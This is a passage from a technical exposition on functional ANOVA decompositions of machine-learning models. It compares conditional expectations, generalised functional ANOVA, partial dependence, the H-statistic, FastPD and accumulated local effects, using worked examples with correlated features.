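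Bénard works out a case with weaker correlation. Six normally distributed features have pairwise correlation 0.5, and the function is sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4. The function doesn't use features 5 and 6, yet each has a main effect of almost exactly 0.5·(x² − 1). Features 2, 3 and 4, which it does use, have main effects of 0.75·(x² − 1). All 64 possible components are nonzero.

In the earlier ten-house data set, large houses usually have a second bathroom. For the price model with the bonus, the formula gives main effects of ±81 for size and ±71 for bathrooms. The interaction for a large house with two bathrooms is then −53, so the plot shows a penalty for this combination even though the model adds a bonus for it.

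The M-plot is a sensible quantity on its own, because E[f | x1] is the best prediction of f given only x1. But adding such curves together counts shared information more than once, since each curve already includes the information its feature carries about the others. The interaction term then has to subtract the excess.

### Keeping the constraint and giving up the formula

Generalised functional ANOVA keeps the orthogonality requirement and abandons the formula. It can't demand full mutual orthogonality, which would distort even additive functions, so it asks for hierarchical orthogonality. Ferrere and colleagues find the principle in work that the statistician Charles Stone published in 1994. Giles Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007 and gave the method its name:

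minimise E[(f(X) − Σ g_S(X_S))²], summed over every S,

subject to E[g_S(X_S)·h(X_T)] = 0 for every T strictly inside S and every function h.

An exact sum can satisfy the constraint, so the smallest possible error is zero and the constraint does all the choosing. The constraint covers infinitely many functions h, but a lemma of Hooker's reduces it to a short list. It is enough that g_S averages zero over each one of its features, given the others:

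E[g_S(X_S) | all features in S except i] = 0, for each i in S.

This works because T always lacks some feature i of S. Once the other features of S are fixed, h is constant and g_S averages to zero over feature i.

For f = x1 + x2, the functions x1 and x2 satisfy the constraint with no interaction term. If the solution is unique, they are the components for any correlation between x1 and x2 other than ±1, although Iwasawa and Matsumori argue that the method doesn't guarantee this result.

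Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, describe the difference between the two decompositions geometrically. At ρ = 0.5, x1 and x2 are arrows of length 1, 60 degrees apart. The perpendicular from the tip of x1 + x2 to the line through x1 meets that line at 1.5·x1, which is the conditional expectation. A line from the same tip parallel to x2 meets it at x1. Il Idrissi and colleagues call this second projection oblique and use oblique projections to characterise the generalised components.

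After this repair, the variance no longer splits cleanly among the components, because the main effects of correlated features may themselves be correlated. Chastaing and colleagues define a generalised index that credits each component with its own variance plus its covariances with components whose feature sets neither contain nor are contained in its own. These indices again sum to 1, but they are harder to read as shares because they can be negative. For f = 2·x1 + x2 with a correlation of −0.9, the variance of f is 1.4 and the index of x2 is (1 − 1.8)/1.4, or −57%. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013), splits the index of a single feature into two parts to show how much of its influence comes through its dependence on other variables, and warns that the conclusion may depend on this split.

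Hierarchical orthogonality is also weaker than the phrase "what no smaller set can explain" suggests, because it compares a component only with subsets of its own features. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while X3 equals their product with probability 0.9 and has the opposite sign otherwise. If f = x1·x2, the generalised decomposition contains only the pair component, yet the single curve 0.8·x3 would explain 64% of the variance. Leaving out x3 is arguably right, since f ignores it, but it means that with three or more features the main effects are not always the best additive approximation to the model.

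### The running example, both ways

For f = x1·x2 with correlation ρ, the average of X2 at a given x1 is ρ·x1, so E[f | x1] = ρ·x1². Subtracting the average prediction, ρ, gives the conditional-expectation main effect, ρ·(x1² − 1).

The generalised main effects have to satisfy

ρ·(x1² − 1) = f1(x1) + E[f2(X2) | x1],

because the interaction now averages zero at every x1. By symmetry, try f1 = a·(x1² − 1) and f2 = a·(x2² − 1). The average of X2² − 1 at a given x1 is ρ²·(x1² − 1), so the equation becomes ρ = a·(1 + ρ²). The main effect of x1 is therefore [ρ/(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² − 1), which agrees with the formula that Bénard gives for this product. At ρ = 0.5, the two decompositions are:

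| | Conditional expectations | Generalised functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main effect of x1 | 0.5·(x1² − 1) | 0.4·(x1² − 1) |
| Interaction | x1·x2 − 0.5·x1² − 0.5·x2² + 0.5 | x1·x2 − 0.4·x1² − 0.4·x2² + 0.3 |
| Variance of each main effect | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Variance of the interaction | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average interaction at a given x1 | −0.125·(x1² − 1) | 0 |

Both decompositions add up to f. At x1 = x2 = 2, for example, the first gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4 and the second gives 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.1 = 4. The last row of the table shows how they differ. The conditional-expectation interaction still contains an inverted U-shaped function of x1 that cancels what the main effects counted twice. The three variances in that decomposition add up to 1.5, more than the variance of f, which is 1.25.

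In the generalised version, the variances add up to 1.09. The remaining 0.16 of the total variance is twice the covariance between the two main effects, which is 0.08. The generalised indices are 32% for each feature and 36% for the interaction.

(The conditional-expectation column matches the components from Iwasawa and Matsumori's comparison with a representative value. That is a coincidence of this function, which is zero whenever either feature is at its mean of zero. For x1 + x2 the two methods disagree.)

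Neither method gives x1 a flat main effect. According to Bénard, this is because x1 alone can partly predict x1·x2 when the features are correlated. The effect grows with the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the interaction accounts for only about 1% of the variance of f, and the two generalised main effects account for the rest. This is a strength when the goal is to describe the predictions compactly on realistic inputs, because the product is nearly x1² when x2 is nearly equal to x1. But it is misleading when the goal is to learn what happens if x1 changes and x2 stays fixed, because f is then a straight line in x1 with slope x2.

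### When the decomposition exists and is unique

With two features, uniqueness fails only if the dependence between them is so extreme that some function of the first is perfectly correlated with some function of the second. To see why, suppose two different solutions exist, and subtract one from the other. The differences d1(x1), d2(x2) and d12(x1, x2) add up to zero. Since d12 is orthogonal to the other two, it must be zero, so d1(X1) = −d2(X2) on the data, which makes d1(X1) and d2(X2) perfectly correlated.

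Stone and Hooker guarantee a unique solution by assuming that the features fill a box and that their joint density lies between two positive constants everywhere in it. This rules out impossible or arbitrarily rare combinations of feature values inside the box. Chastaing and colleagues use a weaker condition that also allows unbounded features. For every division of the features into two groups, the joint density must be at least some fixed fraction M of the product of the two groups' densities.

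The running example fails even the relaxed condition. At ρ = 0.5, the joint density at (3, −3) is about one seven-thousandth of what it would be under independence, and the ratio falls towards zero further out. The example does meet the two weaker assumptions of Il Idrissi and colleagues. The first is that no group of features is an exact function of another group that doesn't contain it. The second limits how strongly functions of different groups may be correlated. With two features, the largest correlation between any function of x1 and any function of x2 must be below 1. For normal features that maximum is |ρ|, so the components in the table are the only ones.

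Features that are exact copies of each other violate all of these conditions. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two binary features that are always equal. The data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so describing the model through x1 alone or through x2 alone yields identical predictions. The paper calls choosing between the two descriptions an arbitrary attribution choice.

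The same problem arises in ordinary tables of categories. A mushroom data set they analyse has 22 features and about 10^14 possible combinations, of which only 8,124 appear. The decomposition would be unique only if every combination had positive probability. They handle the missing combinations by considering main effects first, then pairs, and keeping only terms that the earlier ones can't reproduce. This favours simple explanations, but the chosen decomposition is still not the only valid one.

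### Computing the components

Bénard writes that before 2020 the generalised decomposition had long remained a theoretical tool, because nobody had a practical way to estimate it. Lengerich and colleagues then found a simple procedure, called purification, for models that are constant within the cells of a grid, such as tree ensembles and many additive models with interactions. Purification computes the average of each row or column of an interaction table, weighted by how common the cells are, then subtracts it from the table and adds it to the corresponding main effect. Each step leaves the predictions unchanged, and the procedure repeats until every row and column has a weighted average of zero. With more than two features, it starts from the highest-order tables and works down.

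In the ten-house example, the interaction table starts with 40 for large houses with two bathrooms and zero elsewhere. Four of the five large houses have two bathrooms, so the average over large houses is 32. Moving that average into the size effect leaves 8 for the large houses with two bathrooms and −32 for the large house with one. The one-bathroom and two-bathroom columns now average −6.4 and +6.4, and removing those averages makes the row averages nonzero again. As these steps repeat, the entry for large houses with two bathrooms goes from 40 to 8, 1.6, 5.44 and 3.14, and eventually settles at 4.

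The final interaction is +4 for the eight houses where size and bathrooms match and −16 for the other two. The constant is 291. The main effects are ±60 and ±35, compared with ±81 and ±71 from conditional expectations.

Each step multiplies the distance from the final value by 0.6, the correlation between the features. Lengerich and colleagues state that the remaining averages at least halve at each step for any weights, but this example shows that their convergence bound is too optimistic. Purification can be slow when features are strongly correlated.

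The decomposition also depends on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues consider both uniform weights and weights estimated from the data, and with uniform weights the same table purifies to ±10. Researchers use the name "functional ANOVA" with different weights. For example, Park, Kong and Kim (2025) use it in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* for a version that averages over each feature's own distribution, as if the features were independent. For the running example, that version gives a constant of 0 and an interaction of x1·x2, with no main effects at any correlation.

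Two papers from 2026 replace the repeated sweeps with explicit building blocks. For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues found that dividing a pattern of signs by the probability of each cell gives a pure function. For the ten houses, the pattern is +1 where size and bathrooms match and −1 where they don't. Each matching cell has probability 0.4 and each of the others 0.1, so the function is +2.5 on the matching cells and −10 on the others. Its average among small houses is proportional to 0.4·2.5 − 0.1·10 = 0, and its average over every other row and column is also 0. Multiplying the function by 1.6 gives the +4 and −16 that purification approaches step by step. In general, solving one system of linear equations gives the multipliers for all the building blocks.

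The paper on continuous features, from May 2026, carries the idea over to densities. Ferrere and colleagues assume features between −1 and 1 with a joint density bounded above and away from zero. Up to a constant, the building blocks for a set S are

(product of φ_j(x_j) over j in S) / p_S(x_S),

where p_S is the joint density of the features in S and each φ_j is a Legendre polynomial of degree 1 or more, one of a standard family of polynomials that integrate to zero over the interval. Averaging a block over one of its features multiplies it by p_S, which cancels the denominator, and the polynomial in that feature then integrates to zero. So every block meets Hooker's constraint. In their test case, the density of the first two features is (1 + ρ·x1·x2)/4, and the simplest pure interaction is proportional to x1·x2/(1 + ρ·x1·x2) instead of the plain product.

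Ferrere and colleagues first prove that the blocks for all the sets together form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. Their main theorem is that each component f_S has exactly one expansion in the blocks for S alone, which reduces computing the decomposition to estimating coefficients. This still requires estimating the densities p_S and choosing where to cut off the infinite list of blocks. With ten features, interactions up to pairs and polynomials up to degree 5, there are 1,176 coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and offer no theory of how fast the estimates improve with more data. On six public data sets, its components deviated from hierarchical orthogonality by less than 0.1 on a cosine scale.

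For tree ensembles, Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm counts data points in boxes instead of estimating a density. It forms the boxes by dividing the feature space at the points where a tree splits each feature. Each component is constant within each of its boxes, and the algorithm finds these constants by least squares, with penalties for any row or column that doesn't average zero. It does this separately for each tree and adds up the results, so orthogonality holds exactly within a tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble.

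On the six-feature function above, the total squared error over all components fell from 1.94 with 100 data points to 0.14 with 10,000. In the seven real data sets for which Bénard reports the correlation between an interaction and its main effects, it never exceeded 0.07. The method needs access to the trees themselves, and the computation required rises steeply with their depth. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) introduces TreeHFD as a way around the lack of a closed formula, but still describes computing the decomposition in practice as a difficult and open problem.

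## Partial dependence and the case for averaging features out

In the running example, generalised functional ANOVA gives x1 a curved main effect because x1 helps to predict x2. To find only what the model does with x1, one has to keep x1's information about x2 out of the average. Partial dependence (PD), which Jerome Friedman introduced in a 2001 paper on gradient boosting, does this by averaging over the other features without regard to the value of x1. For a set J of features, PD is the average that P6 refers to, PD_J(x_J) = E[f(x_J, X_rest)]. To estimate it, one sets x_J to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the predictions.

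This example uses the ten-house data and the price model that adds 40 for large houses with two bathrooms. With all ten houses set to large, the model predicts 390 for five and 300 for the other five, so the PD of "large" is 345. The PD of "small" is 225. After centring, size has an effect of ±60, and the same steps give bathrooms ±35. Purification generally gives different numbers from PD, and it gave the same ones here only because each feature divides these houses in half.

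### What PD gets right

If f = g1(x1) + g2(x2), then PD_1 = g1(x1) + E[g2(X2)], which is the original curve plus a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. If f ignores x2, overwriting the x2 column changes no prediction, so PD_2 is flat. When f = x1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, PD therefore attributes the whole function to x1 and nothing to x2, whereas conditional expectations produced three components that each varied as much as f. PD also recovers the shape of a factor in a product, since PD_1 = g(x1)·E[h(X2)] when f = g(x1)·h(x2).

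*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* describes explanations of this kind as "true to the model". Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, also prefer PD to conditional expectations. They cite a causal argument by Dominik Janzing and colleagues and find PD easier to interpret. The causal argument treats the model's inputs as values we can set directly. Setting x1 leaves x2 unchanged, so the distribution used to average over x2 shouldn't depend on x1.

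This argument is strongest when the goal is to understand the model itself, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from using the model to learn about the real relationship between features and outcome. PD needs the function's values at combinations of features that the data may not contain. Anyone can compute those values for a trained model, although an average over unrealistic inputs may not be a useful summary. For the real relationship, the values are unknown unless the features are independent or the analyst makes a further assumption, such as a parametric formula.

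### A flat line in the running example

PD splits f = x1·x2, as before, into a constant of 0.5, two main effects of zero and the interaction x1·x2 − 0.5, which therefore carries all the variance of f. The correlation changes the constant but not the form of the result. At ρ = 0.9, generalised functional ANOVA attributed about 1% of the variance to the interaction, whereas PD still attributes 100% to it.

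The flat main effect accurately describes how the average prediction responds to x1, but not how individual predictions respond. If x1 rises by one unit in every row, the prediction rises in rows with a positive x2 and falls in rows with a negative x2, and the average doesn't change. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that a flat PD curve can hide an interaction in this way. Individual conditional expectation curves show the interaction by plotting one curve per row instead of the average. In the running example, each curve is a straight line through the origin with that row's x2 as its slope.

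The same thing happens with real data. Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a model that predicts bicycle rentals and found no main effect for whether a day is a working day. But that feature interacts strongly with the hour. On working days, people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. Someone who looked only at one-feature PD plots might conclude that the model doesn't use the working-day feature.

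### From a PD surface to an interaction

The surface in a two-feature PD plot combines both features' main effects with any interaction between them. In the original house model, which has no bonus, the PD surface of size and bathrooms takes the values 200, 250, 300 and 350. It slopes in both directions because of the main effects, even though the model contains no interaction. As Iwasawa and Matsumori put it, two-feature PD captures everything up to second order.

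The natural way to isolate the interaction is to subtract the main effects and centre the result. In the house model with the bonus, the interaction for a large house with two bathrooms is 390 − 60 − 35 − 291 = 4.

Extending this to sets of any size gives the shortcut that failed P4 and P5 earlier, with centring added. Iwasawa and Matsumori call it the PD-based naive decomposition and prove that it meets P1 to P3. They knew of no earlier paper where it was written out, though Hiabu and colleagues had already derived the version without centring. Iwasawa and Matsumori think many people rely on the naive decomposition without saying so, because a popular measure of interaction strength depends on it.

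### The H-statistic

Friedman proposed that measure with Bogdan Popescu. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the fact that if features j and k do not interact, their joint PD is the sum of their separate PDs, once all three are centred. They measure how far a model departs from this:

H²_jk = Σ (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / Σ PD_jk²,

where both sums run over the rows of the data. The expression in the numerator's brackets is the naive interaction. The ratio is meant to give the share of the variance of the joint PD that the two separate curves leave unexplained. It is 0.009 for the house model with the bonus, and 1 for the running example at every correlation.

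Friedman and Popescu tested the approach on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the target. Features 1 to 3 entered as a three-way product, features 4 and 5 interacted, and features 6 to 8 had separate additive effects. A related statistic, which measures one feature's interaction with all the others together, was high for features 1 to 3, lower but still substantial for 4 and 5, and showed no evidence of interaction for features 6 to 10. They compared these values with a baseline obtained by refitting the model to artificial data sets with no interactions.

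They also warned that if a target function contains a curve in x1 alone, a model can approximate part of that curve with an interaction between x1 and a closely correlated feature. The model then contains an interaction that the target does not. Their remedy is to make tree-building algorithms less likely to mix correlated features along one path.

Neither the baseline nor this remedy shows whether subtracting PD functions isolates the interaction in a given model. The simulation couldn't reveal a failure to isolate it, because the simulation drew the features independently of one another.

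The ratio can mislead even without correlated features. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) fitted a boosted tree ensemble to simulated data in which features 1 and 2 interact. H ranked the pairs {8, 9} and {7, 10} highest, although the true function uses none of those four features. The denominator is probably the cause. Features with almost no effect have an almost flat joint PD, so H divides one tiny number by another. Friedman and Popescu had suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions when the aim is to find influential interactions, which avoids the tiny denominator.

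### The counterexample

When features are correlated, the numerator itself can be wrong. In the earlier three-feature example from Iwasawa and Matsumori, f = x1·x2·x3, with X1 = U, X2 = U + V and X3 = W for independent U, V and W with mean 0 and variance 1. PD_1 and PD_13 are zero and PD_3 is x3, so the naive interaction of features 1 and 3 is −x3, the component that violated P4 and P5.

The H-statistic's numerator averages E[X3²] = 1 and its denominator averages zero, so its population value is infinite. A sample gives a finite number because the sample mean of X2 is never exactly zero. With 1,000 rows, that mean is typically about 0.045 away from zero, so H² is roughly 1/0.045², or about 500, though it is supposed to be a share of variance. More data makes the estimate larger. For the pair {1, 2}, the numerator and denominator are both zero in the population, so the sample estimate is a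 ratio of two sampling errors.

Changing the denominator makes the statistic finite but doesn't correct it. If U, V and W are normal, f has variance 4, and dividing by it attributes 25% of that variance to a two-way interaction of features 1 and 3. Iwasawa and Matsumori also mention an unnormalised version of H, which drops the denominator. It gives 1, which is just the standard deviation of x3.

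The nonzero H is still correct here, because features 1 and 3 do interact in this model. Raising x1 by one changes the prediction by x2·x3. Since the naive split satisfies P2, its interaction for a pair can be nonzero only if some term of the model needs both features. A nonzero numerator computed from exact PD functions is therefore sound evidence that the model combines the two features somewhere. However, H fails as a measure of the interaction's strength, and the naive component fails as a picture of the interaction. A zero numerator also doesn't prove that two features never interact, as the pair {1, 2} shows.

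### Where the trouble comes from

Without centring, a related symptom appears with only two features, as it did for x1·x2. Gevaert and Saeys give an example in which it could mislead a reader of the plots, f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where both features have mean zero. With c for E[X1·X2], the uncentred split is

c + (x1 − c) + (x2 − c) + (x1·x2 + c).

The sum is correct, but the main effects average −c and the interaction averages 2c. At c = 0.5, the main effect at x1 = 0.3 is −0.2, so this value appears to lower the prediction, even though it is above the average of x1 and the PD curve for x1 slopes upwards.

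Both symptoms arise because PD's removal operators aren't separable. Removing features 1 and 2 together takes both values from the same row, which preserves their correlation, while removing them one at a time loses it. With only two features, the two results differ by a constant, here c, which centring can absorb. With three features, the difference can depend on the third. For x1·x2·x3 the difference is x3, which appears as the −x3 term.

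Gevaert and Saeys observe that drawing each feature separately from its own distribution would make the operators separable. But it would also change the average. In the three-feature example, feature 3 would lose its main effect, because separate draws remove the correlation between X1 and X2 that produced it.

### The repair

The repair is the construction theorem's recursion with PD as its starting point, so it meets all six requirements. Iwasawa and Matsumori call it the PD-based proper decomposition. Its main effects are those of the naive split, and its interaction of features 1 and 3 is

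f_13 = PD_13(x1, x3) − E[PD_13(x1, X3)] − E[PD_13(X1, x3)] + a constant.

The next table sets the two versions side by side for the counterexample, with variances for normal U, V and W.

| Features | PD | Naive component | Variance | Proper component | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | x3 | x3 | 1 | x3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
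| 1, 3 | 0 | −x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | −x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | x1·x2·x3 | x1·x2·x3 + x3 | 7 | x1·x2·x3 − x3 | 3 |

The naive variances add up to 10, although the variance of f is 4. Three of the naive components are copies of x3 with different signs, and the three-feature component has to offset the excess. The two remaining proper components happen to be uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 4.

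The difference between the two interactions of features 1 and 3 is, up to a constant, the failure of separability:

[R_1(R_2(f)) − R_12(f)] + [R_3(R_2(f)) − R_23(f)].

The first bracket is 0 − x3 and the second is 0, which accounts for the whole error.

If all the features are independent, both brackets vanish and the two decompositions coincide. They also coincide at any correlation if f has no interactions of three or more features. A term that uses only two features becomes a constant when both are averaged out, so the brackets can contain only constants, which centring removes. The naive split is therefore safe for the running example, for an additive model with pairwise terms, and for a boosted ensemble whose trees each use at most two features.

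### The case for leaving the split unrepaired

The repair loses a property of the naive split, in which the components for a set and all its subsets add up to that set's PD, apart from constants. For {1, 3} in the table, the naive components add up to x3 − x3 = 0, which is PD_13, but the proper components for the same subsets add up to x3.

Hiabu and colleagues make this additive relation the defining rule of their decomposition. Their condition, which they call marginal identification, is that averaging the model over the joint distribution of any group of features S must leave exactly the components that use none of those features. Equivalently, the averages of the components that use at least one feature in S must sum to zero, though each average need not be zero.

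They prove that only the naive split without centring satisfies this for every S. In the counterexample, averaging over X1 and X2 turns the two copies of −x3 into −2·x3 and the three-feature component into 2·x3. The strange −x3 terms are needed to cancel that component and give the correct total.

In practice, this lets one remove a feature from a trained model by deleting every component that contains it. Hiabu and colleagues apply this to discrimination, using a simulation in which men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Salary is one unit per hour, plus 20 for men. A fair model should keep the salary difference due to hours and drop the extra 20 for men.

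The median predicted gap between men and women was 29.79 for the full model. Retraining without sex as a feature left the gap at 29.79, because working hours were so strongly associated with sex that the new model could use them instead. Deleting the components that involve sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that working hours explain. On a census data set for predicting high incomes, the gap was 0.13 for the full model, 0.07 after retraining without sex, and 0.05 after deleting the components that involve sex.

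Interpreting this deletion as removing a direct effect assumes that sex influences hours and that both influence salary. The simulation also doesn't show that the naive split is better than the alternatives, because the salary rule is additive and any method with additive recovery would remove the same 20 from it.

The naive and proper decompositions give different results when a feature is removed from the counterexample, x1·x2·x3. Suppose feature 2 is protected. Averaging it out leaves 0, and so does deleting the naive components that contain it. Deleting the proper components that contain it leaves x3, which is not the averaged model. The naive decomposition is therefore the right one for removing features and for the Shapley values that Hiabu and colleagues derive from its components. But its individual interaction terms can't be read as interactions, so plotting interactions requires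 the proper decomposition.

### Estimating every term

Both versions require PD functions for many sets of features, and computing them directly is slow. Each evaluation point requires a prediction for every row of background data, the sample over which PD averages, for each of the 2^d feature sets. Liu and colleagues developed FastPD, an algorithm for tree models that avoids most of the repetition.

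Each leaf of a tree is a box in feature space with a constant value. The PD of a set S at a point is therefore a weighted sum of the values of the leaves whose boxes contain the point's values for S. Each leaf's weight is the share of background rows whose other features fall inside its box. FastPD passes the background data through the tree once and records, for every leaf and every group of features on the path to it, which rows would reach the leaf if the tree ignored its splits on that group. It then computes each weight by counting rows. The amount of computation grows with the number of background rows plus the number of evaluation points, instead of their product.

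With the same 8,000 rows used as background data and as the points to explain, seven features, and 20 trees of depth five, direct computation took 13,722 seconds (nearly four hours), while FastPD took 1.26 seconds. FastPD's memory use and running time rise steeply with tree depth, so it suits the shallow trees of boosted ensembles. Using it on other kinds of model would require first training a tree ensemble on the model's predictions, which adds an approximation error.

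Friedman's 2001 paper already contained a shortcut for trees, but it can give wrong answers when features are correlated. At a split on a feature that should be averaged out, the shortcut follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Suppose a tree for the house model with the bonus splits on size first and then on bathrooms. For "large", the shortcut enters the branch for large houses, where four of the five have two bathrooms, and returns 0.8·390 + 0.2·300 = 372, which is the conditional average. A tree that splits on bathrooms first can make identical predictions, but the shortcut returns 0.5·390 + 0.5·300 = 345 for it, which is the true PD.

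Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a common algorithm for Shapley values, relies on the same approximation. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can give different values for two trees with identical predictions, and that its error can remain even with unlimited data. FastPD's estimates converge to the model's partial dependence.

On 33 of 96 public data sets, the shortcut and FastPD differed by more than 30% in the importance they gave to the leading components. Running FastPD with only 100 background rows produced differences that large on nine. On the census data, FastPD showed that prime working age slightly raises the predicted income of husbands and has an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut showed no effect for either.

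FastPD builds its components with the unrepaired formula, so when features are correlated, its interaction terms can contain errors like the −x3. The PD functions it estimates could also be used to compute the proper decomposition, which only requires averaging them further.

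## Accumulated local effects and the case for self-consistent components

Partial dependence averages a model's predictions, often including predictions for inputs that never occur. Accumulated local effects (ALE) instead average small changes in the prediction, each measured close to real data. Apley proposed the method in 2016 and published a journal version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020.

### One feature at a time

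For a smooth f, computing the ALE main effect of x1 takes four steps:

1. Take the derivative ∂f/∂x1, the rate at which the prediction changes with x1 while every other feature stays fixed.
2. At each value z, average this derivative over the inputs that have x1 = z.
3. Accumulate the averages by integrating them from the lowest value of x1 upwards.
4. Centre the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

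In symbols,

f1(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lower bound up to x1.

With a finite data set, we replace exact values of z with bins, and derivatives with differences across each bin. Suppose the five small houses in the ten-house data measure between 80 and 100 square metres and the five large ones between 100 and 120. A hypothetical model adds 2 (thousand) per square metre in houses with one bathroom and 3 in houses with two. For each small house, we evaluate the model at 80 and at 100 square metres, keeping the number of bathrooms fixed, and take the difference. Four of the differences are 40 and one is 60, so the average is 44. In the upper bin, one difference is 40 and four are 60, so the average is 56. The accumulated curve is 0 at 80 square metres, 44 at 100 and 100 at 120. To centre the curve, Apley's estimator assigns each house the value at the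 upper edge of its bin and subtracts the average of these values, which is 72. The final curve is −72 at 80 square metres, −28 at 100 and 28 at 120. PD would rise by 50 in each bin, because it averages over all ten houses, half of which have two bathrooms.

Each difference is between two predictions for the same house, with only the floor area changed. If the model also added a fixed sum for a second bathroom, that sum would cancel, whereas an M-plot would include part of it in the effect of floor area. Apley compares this to paired differences in experiments, which block out nuisance variables. The same cancellation explains why ALE recovers additive models. If f = g1(x1) + g2(x2), the derivative with respect to x1 is g1′(x1) whatever x2 is, so averaging changes nothing and integration returns g1 up to a constant.

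The ALE estimate can depend on how the bins are chosen. Apley places the edges at quantiles so that every bin holds the same number of data points. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) tested bins of equal width on 60 data points. The feature's effect was wavy over half its range and flat over the other half. Five bins blurred the wave, and fifty gave noisy estimates. Their method chooses the widths automatically, and it used six bins for the wavy half and one for the flat half.

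### Pairs, and the running example

For a pair of features, ALE takes the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, or the double difference across the four corners of a grid cell. It averages this over inputs near each pair of values, then accumulates the averages over the rectangle between the lower corner and (x1, x2).

The resulting surface usually still contains one-feature effects, because those effects depend on where the accumulation starts. ALE therefore computes the ALE main effects of the surface, not of f, subtracts them, and centres what is left. The construction theorem requires subtracting the surface's own main effects, and the PD shortcut breaks this rule.

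In the running example, f = x1·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2. Its average among inputs with x1 = z is ρz, which integrates to (ρ/2)·x1². After centring, the main effect is (ρ/2)·(x1² − 1).

The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so accumulating from a lower corner (a1, a2) gives (x1 − a1)(x2 − a2). The derivative of this surface with respect to x1 is x2 − a2, which averages ρ·x1 − a2 at a given x1. The surface's own main effect in x1 is therefore (ρ/2)·x1² − a2·x1, up to a constant. Subtracting it and its counterpart for x2 removes every trace of the starting corner and leaves

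f12 = x1·x2 − (ρ/2)·(x1² + x2²),

which already averages zero. At ρ = 0.5, the full decomposition is

0.5 + 0.25·(x1² − 1) + 0.25·(x2² − 1) + [x1·x2 − 0.25·(x1² + x2²)].

Apley's 2016 paper prints the main effect as ρ·(x1² − 1), twice the value here. Applying ALE again, this time to the interaction f12, shows that the value here is correct. The derivative of f12 with respect to x1 is x2 − ρ·x1, which averages zero at every x1, so f12 contains no ALE main effect. With the printed main effect, the interaction's derivative would average −ρ·x1 instead.

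Removing the main effects also changes how to read an interaction plot. Apley trained a boosted tree ensemble on census records of 30,162 people to predict the log-odds of a high income. For 75-year-olds, the interaction surface of age and weekly hours falls by 0.5 between 35 and 80 hours. Adding the main effect of hours turns this drop into a rise of about 0.6 in the predicted log-odds.

### The case for ALE

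PD also recovers additive models, so Apley's argument for ALE rests mainly on its reliability when features are correlated. He returned to his 200 points along the line x2 = x1, set the target to x1 + x2², and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x1, the PD curve was far too high because it averaged in predictions for low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no data and overestimated the target. The ALE curves stayed close to the true line and parabola. With neural networks trained on 50 simulated data sets, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

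These experiments compare each curve with the function that generated the data. The PD curve was a correct average of the fitted tree's predictions, and its error came from what the tree predicts where it has no data. So the experiments favour ALE for learning about the real relationship, or for describing the model on the kind of inputs it will receive, but they don't show that PD is wrong about the fitted function.

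ALE protects less against extrapolation for pairs of features than for single features. If two features are strongly correlated, many cells of the grid are empty, and ALE has to accumulate effects across them to reach the cells with data. Apley fills each empty cell with the average from the nearest occupied cell and marks the empty cells on the plot.

ALE also takes less computation than PD. For a set of k features and n data points, ALE needs 2^k·n model evaluations, however fine the grid. PD on a grid of K values per feature needs K^k·n. At K = 50, that is 25 times as many for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair. On the census data, the ALE surface for a pair took about 15 seconds on a laptop, while PD took about 35 minutes on a coarser grid and produced a nearly identical plot.

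Apley states the remaining argument, self-consistency, as a decomposition theorem. The ALE components of all feature sets add up to f and satisfy P4 and P5, so a second pass leaves each of them unchanged. No other sum for f has this property under ALE. If f is a sum of functions g_J that a second pass leaves unchanged, applying the operator for J to both sides gives f_J on the left and only g_J on the right, so the two are equal.

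The proof works through the subtraction one order at a time. Let L_J(f) be the accumulated surface for J before any subtraction. Apley subtracts from it the effects of sets with one feature fewer, then of sets with two fewer, and so on down to the constant. Because L_J(f) is zero wherever one of its features is at its lower bound, accumulating it again returns the same surface. Applying L_J to any function that lacks a feature of J gives zero, because the derivative with respect to that feature is zero. Once the procedure has removed all pair effects, for example, the later steps subtract only one-feature functions and constants, which can't reintroduce a pair effect.

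The three-feature product that defeated the PD shortcut shows this at work. For the same features, with U, V and W normal, ALE gives

- main effect of feature 3: x3
- interaction of features 1 and 3: 0.5·(x1² − 1)·x3
- interaction of features 2 and 3: 0.25·(x2² − 2)·x3
- three-feature interaction: x1·x2·x3 − 0.5·x1²·x3 − 0.25·x2²·x3

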